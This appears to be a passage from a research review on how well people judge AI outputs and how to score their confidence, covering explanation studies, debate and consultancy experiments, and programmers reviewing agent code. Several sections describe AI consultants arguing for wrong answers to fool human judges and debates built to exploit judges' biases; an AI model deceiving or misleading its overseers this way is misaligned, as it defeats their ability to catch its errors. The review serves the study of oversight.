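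In the three-stage puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. A closer analysis covers 206 cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Going by the published percentages, the AI was right in 108 of them. After seeing only the AI's answer, people were right in 64.8 percent of the cases where the AI was right and 33.7 percent of those where it was wrong. After they saw the explanation, the first figure fell to 62.0 percent and the second stayed the same, so the explanations didn't help people catch more of the AI's errors overall.

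The extra confidence barely affects the linear score, but it clearly lowers the quadratic one. If everyone had given the average confidence rating, with the 1-to-5 scale converted to 0 to 1, the quadratic score would fall from −0.43 after the AI's answer to −0.53 after its explanation. These figures are rough because they ignore any difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The puzzles also had eight options, so a rating in the middle of the scale may not have meant 75 percent sure.

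People's initial confidence strongly affected whether they switched to the AI's answer. Those who gave their own answer the lowest confidence rating switched 81.8 percent of the time, and those who gave the highest switched 35.9 percent of the time. Switching more often when unsure helps only if people tend to be surer when they are right.

Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, in which the AI was right on six of ten problems. Among 100 people solving visual puzzles, those who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Among 80 people solving verbal problems from the law school admission test (LSAT), explanations helped. People who saw them corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only its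 answers, and had an accuracy of 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent.

One plausible reason is that a written argument is easier to check against a written problem than against a pattern of shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models, and each group had only 20 people. Neither experiment recorded people's confidence in their answers, so it is unclear whether those who benefited from the explanations also knew when they were right.

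Bo and colleagues did record participants' confidence, and their results on LSAT questions are less encouraging. Each of the 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and two questions about the number of beans in a jar, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The LSAT advice was wrong half the time. Participants saw either ordinary advice or one of three modified versions: advice with a reminder to verify the information, advice with uncertain words highlighted in colour, or an argument without the final answer.

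On the LSAT questions, people's accuracy rose from 36.0 to 46.1 percent with the AI's advice. It would have reached 62.1 percent if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had it. Their confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5, rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

This result is about changes in confidence, so it doesn't quite show that people were surest when they were wrong. Suppose one person keeps a right answer and their confidence stays at 4, while another switches to a wrong answer and their confidence goes from 1 to 3. Confidence rose more for the wrong answer but is still higher for the right one. A signed score uses the final confidence, so it could be positive even in an experiment with this result. Bo and colleagues chart the changes but don't publish the figures needed to calculate the score.

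The reminder to verify was the only version in which people's confidence rose less when they wrongly followed the advice than when they rightly followed it. It also had the best ratio of following good advice to following bad advice, 1.62 compared with 1.17 for ordinary advice. Neither benefit appeared clearly in the bean-counting task. Bo and colleagues made 16 comparisons of confidence within groups, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so the one-line reminder's effect on confidence needs another test.

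### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could infer an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different aims: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw situations from the game with one of four kinds of explanation, chose the agent's goal, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

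The published counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence level are enough to calculate a signed score. The table converts the five levels to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Linear score | Score adjusted for four options | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
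| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 0.63 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 0.58 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.53 |

The linear score is harsh here because a random guess is wrong three times out of four. The adjusted score subtracts only a third of the stated confidence for a wrong answer, so random guesses average 0 at any confidence level. With this adjustment, two of the scores change from negative to positive, but the order stays the same.

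Average confidence hardly reflected accuracy. People were more confident but less often right with the description of the next action than with the reward forecast. The AUCs show that they also had little idea which of their individual answers were right. With the description, people who were "very confident" were right only 20.8 percent of the time.

Some explanations may have misled people, not just failed to inform them. With the map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for each goal, the agent's neural network relied on different parts of the screen from those people thought important. But each person answered only four questions per type of explanation, the survey had no attention checks after the start, and some participants said it was confusing.

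### Why the studies disagree about confidence

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found a correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy within individuals and described people as "fairly well-calibrated". But Towers and colleagues found a weak relationship between the two and described people as overconfident.

Part of the difference comes from the measure. The 2020 figure compares each confidence rating with a person's average accuracy at that rating, and averaging removes most of the scatter. For the video explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man study, accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 49, 56 and 60 percent at the higher levels. Leaving out the five "very unconfident" answers, the correlation between confidence level and average accuracy is 0.95. Yet the AUC is only 0.56, because many wrong answers had high confidence.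 The AUC is the relevant measure for a team lead deciding which individual verdicts to recheck.

The choice of scale changed the sign of two scores in the Ms. Pac-Man table, but it matters less for this purpose because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Scales with few steps do produce many ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5. But Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities and still found AUCs of about 0.6, so a coarse scale can't be the main reason for the weak results.

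What people are judging probably matters more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 for people's confidence in their own test answers.

| What people judged | AUC |
|---|---|
| Their own answers in a learning test | 0.70–0.75 |
| A language model's answers, with matched wording | 0.65–0.69 |
| A language model's answers, with ordinary explanations | 0.59–0.60 |
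| An agent's goal, from an explanation | 0.47–0.56 |

These experiments differed in many ways, and the learning test had only six questions, but the pattern is plausible. People answering from memory can notice that they are struggling, while an AI's explanation reads fluently whether the answer is right or wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used the same method on two datasets and found that people's confidence tracked their accuracy better on the census data than on the student data. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Someone who knows when to doubt their judgement of billing code may therefore not know when to doubt their judgement of security code.

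Feedback helps when there is a reliable clue to learn from, as in the dots experiment. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, found that feedback helped less when people predicted incomes. In their first study, 128 people made 20 predictions without AI and learned after each one whether they were right. Cau and Spano classed 90.6 percent of them as overconfident and 0.8 percent as underconfident. Twenty predictions are too few to classify an individual reliably, but chance alone would have put similar numbers in each group.

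In their second study, 159 people had similar training, including a report on whether they were overconfident, and then made 20 more predictions. Without AI, neither their accuracy nor their calibration improved. This result is less encouraging than that of *Are You Really Sure?*, which found that calibration feedback brought confidence closer to accuracy.

People who answered first and then saw the AI's prediction and confidence became better calibrated, but Cau and Spano attribute this to copying the AI's predictions and confidence rather than assessing them. A reviewer who did the same would get a good signed score whenever the agent's confidence was well calibrated, without checking any code. To detect this, a lead could convert the agent's displayed confidence into a signed belief, score it on the same changes, and check whether the reviewer scores higher.

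## Experiments on people overseeing AI: debate judges and code reviewers

A lead can score a reviewer only when somebody knows whether the agent was right. Scoring will get harder as AI systems come to know more than the people who check them. Researchers study this problem in advance by building a knowledge gap into an experiment. A judge answers questions about a story with little or no access to the text, while one or two experts can read all of it. The judge must rely on the experts, but the researchers know the answers and can score the judge.

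In a debate, two experts argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. In a consultancy, the judge hears from a single expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. A judge who believes every consultant is therefore right only 50 percent of the time. This removes the advantage of always believing the expert, which the agent score difference was also designed to do. Consultancy is the baseline for debate, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy can induce automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine.

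### Paying judges to abstain

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 16 freelance judges on a signed scale. The judges had up to five minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story. They saw short extracts from the story and could search it. For some questions, they also read human-written arguments for both answers, followed by counter-arguments.

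Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle meant abstaining, and the three steps toward each answer meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in it. Parrish and colleagues used two payment schemes, shown here in dollars per question.

| Judge's answer | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Right, complete confidence | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Right, moderate confidence | +0.45 | +0.40 |
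| Right, slight confidence | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Abstain | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, slight confidence | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Wrong, moderate confidence | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, complete confidence | −0.60 | −0.55 |

The published payment table has no row for a right answer with slight confidence, but the expected earnings printed beside it imply the missing values. Under the first scheme, a judge who was always slightly confident and right half the time would earn $25 from 200 questions, an average of 12.5 cents per question. A wrong answer costs 5 cents, so a right one must earn 30 cents.

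Both schemes work like certainty-based marking. Under the first scheme, choosing slight confidence instead of abstaining earns 15 cents more if the answer is right and 20 cents less if it is wrong. This raises the expected payment when the probability of being right is above 20/35, or about 57 percent. The thresholds for the other confidence levels can be calculated the same way.

| Change in answer | First scheme | Second scheme |
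|---|---|---|
| Abstain to slight confidence | 57% | 71% |
| Slight to moderate | 62.5% | 76% |
| Moderate to complete | 67% | 81% |

Parrish and colleagues give rounder thresholds. Under the first scheme, they say judges should abstain below 60 percent and claim complete confidence from 70 percent. Under the second, their thresholds are 75 and 85 percent. They compared strategies only at accuracies five percentage points apart, so each of their thresholds is the first accuracy they checked above the true threshold.

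Compared with abstaining, the worst possible answer loses 75 cents under both schemes, while the best gains 45 cents under the first and 25 cents under the second. The second scheme therefore discourages high confidence partly by paying less for it and partly by charging more for mistakes made with less confidence.

Parrish and colleagues changed the payments because judges had been more confident than expected. In a survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive or because they thought their job was to pick an answer. When the researchers introduced the new payments, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. The new payments may therefore explain only part of what followed.

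Averaged over the conditions, abstentions rose from 7 to 23 percent of questions, while wrong answers fell from 19 to 14 percent and right answers from 74 to 64 percent. If the questions were equally hard, the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right about 64 percent of the time. That rate is between the first scheme's threshold of 57 percent and the second's of 71 percent, so on average the judges responded sensibly to both schemes.

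The arguments didn't help. Under the first scheme, judges were right on about 75 percent of questions without arguments and 72 to 73 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. They also gave more confident wrong answers after reading arguments. Under the second scheme, the arguments had no clear effect.

### A charge for every extra round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, stopped judges from reading the story at all. The judges saw only what the experts wrote and the short quotations they chose to reveal. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The final score was

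log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × *t*

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is the logarithmic rule with a charge for time. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average.

The charge doesn't weaken the judge's incentive to be honest, because it is already fixed when they give their final probability. It does affect how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure and expects one more round to leave them either 90 or 70 percent sure, with equal probability. Their expected logarithmic score is −0.72 if they stop and −0.675 after the extra round. The gain of 0.047 is slightly smaller than the charge, so they should stop. A code reviewer with other changes waiting faces a similar choice before running one more test.

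The table adds 1 to the published averages so that an immediate guess scores 0. The last column also adds back the 0.05 deducted for each round in the average session, to show roughly how the judges did before this penalty.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy | ECE | Score | Score before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 84% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human consultants | 74% | 0.17 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
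| AI debaters (GPT-4) | 78% | 0.16 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| AI consultants (GPT-4) | 80% | 0.17 | −0.16 | 0.05 |

Judges who heard from human consultants were right 74 percent of the time but scored slightly worse than guessing, even before the charge was subtracted. Someone equally accurate who always gave their confidence as 74 percent would have scored 0.17, so the judges' confidence ratings made their verdicts less useful than a fixed percentage would have. This was also true in the human debates, though to a lesser extent, since always answering with 84 percent confidence would have scored 0.37.

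The problem in all four settings was that judges were overconfident when they claimed to be 90 to 100 percent sure. In the human debates, verdicts given with at least 95 percent confidence were right 88 percent of the time. The logarithmic rule penalizes such overconfidence heavily, and judges could see the penalty in advance because the screen showed, for each answer, the score they would get if it proved right.

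Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40 percent of the time, usually by withholding the decisive passage. GPT-4 was much worse at arguing for wrong answers and fooled them only 13 percent of the time. This may be why consultancy with GPT-4 looked as good as debate. A more capable model could be better at deceiving judges.

Judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the session after one round, before either expert could answer the other. The 0.05 penalty for continuing may have contributed, although confident judges would have had little reason to continue even without it. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round or rewarding correct verdicts more.

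### Confidence that finds the mistakes

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested people as judges of arguments made entirely by language models. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, stating their confidence in steps of 5 percentage points up to 95 percent. They were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies. Their Brier scores were also better after debates, and they tended to be underconfident.

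The judges' confidence would help a lead choose which verdicts to recheck. In debates where the judge read a finished transcript, 65 percent of verdicts had at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were right. In a batch of 100 verdicts, about 4 of the 12 mistakes would be among the 65 confident verdicts and 8 among the other 35. Rechecking only those 35 would therefore find about two-thirds of the mistakes. The judges were underconfident about the less confident verdicts, which were right about 77 percent of the time although each had less than 75 percent confidence.

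The judges' training may have contributed to these results. During training, Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score to encourage honest confidence. Many judges wrongly thought they should always claim as much confidence as possible, which is the best strategy under the linear score but not under the quadratic one. The researchers then removed the score from the screen, asked for well-calibrated answers and had everyone play a calibration game for an hour or two. Like the results from Pittsburgh and Ohio, this suggests that it is better to tell people plainly that honest answers score best on average than to expect them to infer it from the numbers.

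In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a debate, an opponent can expose a misleading argument, whereas a judge in a consultancy has to notice it alone.

### When debate helps less

Later studies mostly confirm that consultancy makes people too confident. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. On the quadratic signed scale, debate raised the score from −0.09 to 0.08, and consultancy lowered it from −0.06 to −0.34. These judges already had opinions about the claims, unlike judges of an obscure science-fiction story. Debate's advantage over consultancy was more than three times as large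 for people with mainstream beliefs as for sceptics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 percent, but 22.5 percent of beliefs changed from right to wrong and only 20.0 percent from wrong to right. Confidence also rose in one kind of debate, where 4.4 percent of beliefs changed from right to wrong and 20.7 percent from wrong to right. A lead who looked only at confidence would conclude that consultancy had worked better.

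Debates can mislead people as well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested 297 judges on debates manipulated to exploit a known bias. Accuracy was about the same at every level of confidence, and the most confident judges, who gave ratings of 6 or 7, were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19 percent higher odds of choosing the side the bias favoured, although this estimate was barely statistically significant. A linear score is negative when accuracy at a fixed level of confidence is below 50 percent, so the most confident judges would have lost points on average.

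*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate helps less when the judge can read the source passage, so part of its benefit may come from revealing evidence the judge can't otherwise see. This could explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit, since their judges could search the story. Code reviewers are in much the same position, because they can see the whole change.

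Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on programming and logic problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models, with judges approving wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejecting right ones about as often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

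One written critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement. A team could try this with little effort by having a second model criticise each change before a person reviews it. The reviewer would still have to check whether the criticism is right, and the experiment doesn't show how the critique would affect people's confidence.

### Programmers and silent defects

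*Looks Fine to Me* studies a task closer to code review. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it visibly failed its checks, and one where it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

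In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges and refunds, but its faulty version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. They left 43 silent defects in place, and in 34 of those cases they gave a rating of 4 or 5. A lead who rechecked only the solutions rated 3 or below would have found 9 of the 43.

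The published averages are enough to calculate a linear score for the silent-defect tasks. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Defects fixed | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |
| Mean confidence, defect fixed | 4.30 (0.825) | 4.22 (0.805) |
| Mean confidence, defect left in | 4.12 (0.780) | 3.94 (0.735) |
| Linear score | −0.33 | 0.06 |

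For round one, the score is (10 × 0.825 − 26 × 0.780)/36 = −0.33. For round two, it is (18 × 0.805 − 17 × 0.735)/35 = 0.06.

Nearly all of the improvement in round two came from fixing more defects rather than from better calibration, even though participants had seen how their first three solutions did before the round started. If they had fixed as many defects as they did in round two but kept their confidence from round one, they would have scored 0.05. They would have scored −0.31 if their confidence had changed but their success rate had not.

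The participants' quadratic score would be no higher than −1.30 in round one and −0.48 in round two, because their average confidence was high in both. Even in round two, they would have done worse than someone who admitted to guessing, who would have scored 0.

Participants fixed more defects because their checks improved, not because they checked more often. In both rounds, they went beyond the required checks on about 92 percent of the silent-defect tasks, but they recognised the defect in 31 percent of cases in round one and 54 percent in round two. In 23 of the 71 attempts across both rounds, the participant stopped at general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In another 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant.

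Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness separated caught defects from missed ones better than their confidence ratings did. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. A lead could use both measures to help choose what to recheck, though reviewers could easily inflate their thoroughness ratings if their pay depended on them.

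These scores need care for three reasons.

- **The ratings are about the final solution.** In four cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They had judged the agent correctly, yet the score counts them as wrong.
- **The bottom of the scale is ambiguous.** A rating of 1 could mean "I'm guessing" or "I'm sure this is wrong". If it meant certainty that the solution was wrong, and 3 meant a guess, the scores would be −0.22 and 0.09.
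- **The calculation covers only faulty code.** Someone who doubted every solution would do well on these tasks and badly on the ones where the agent was right.

### Confidence in the verdict itself

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, avoid the first and third problems. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, about half of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. Participants said whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

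Participants accepted 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0 percent of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. For one function, 92 percent of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, and 10 percent recognised the wrong one as wrong.

Dividing the ratings by 5 gives an average confidence of about 0.81. The linear score is 0.39 on correct assertions and −0.02 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.19. The quadratic score is much worse, at about −0.29. Someone with the same accuracy who always reported being 61 percent sure would have scored 0.05.

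Written explanations didn't help overall, and incomplete ones seem to have done harm. With no explanation, participants were right 62.7 percent of the time and their confidence averaged 3.99. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, they were right 54.3 percent of the time and their confidence averaged 4.25. The quadratic score would fall from about −0.23 to −0.58. The rise in confidence was statistically clear, but the drop in accuracy was clear only in comparison with complete explanations.

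Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict accuracy in this experiment. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so a lead can't rely on inexperienced reviewers to say when a change is too difficult for them.

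### From the laboratory to real oversight

These experiments are small, and some of the most interesting results depend on very few cases. Parrish and colleagues had 16 judges. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, many from one university's debate team, who served as both judges and experts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11, from just six people, when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

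If that pattern holds, it is another reason to expect reviewers to catch fewer faults in ordinary work than in a test with many planted faults. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in that study were faulty, and one participant said failing a task in the first round had made them suspect a trap.

The high error rate also affects what the percentages mean, as it does when a lead plants faults. A judge might be 80 percent sure that a consultant is arguing for the wrong answer. If the same argument came from an agent that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the judge should be about 17 percent sure that it is wrong. Good calibration in a debate experiment doesn't show that people would make this adjustment.

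Some of the official answers used to score judges may be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answers were correct, and estimated from the replies that a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5 percent accuracy. Under a quadratic score, a judge who is certain of the right answer loses 3 points whenever the answer key is wrong. A few wrong entries could therefore lower a very good judge's score more than a hesitant judge's.

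*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. People fact-checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of more careful human raters. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

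Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, so a team that adopts such a tool should keep testing whether it helps.

Jain and colleagues let raters answer "Can't confidently assess" but counted that answer as wrong, just like a mistaken verdict. This makes sense for measuring how many sentences people can settle, but as a measure of oversight it hides the difference between a rater who approves a false sentence and one who asks for help. A signed score would give the request for help a zero, and a lead could send that sentence to someone else.
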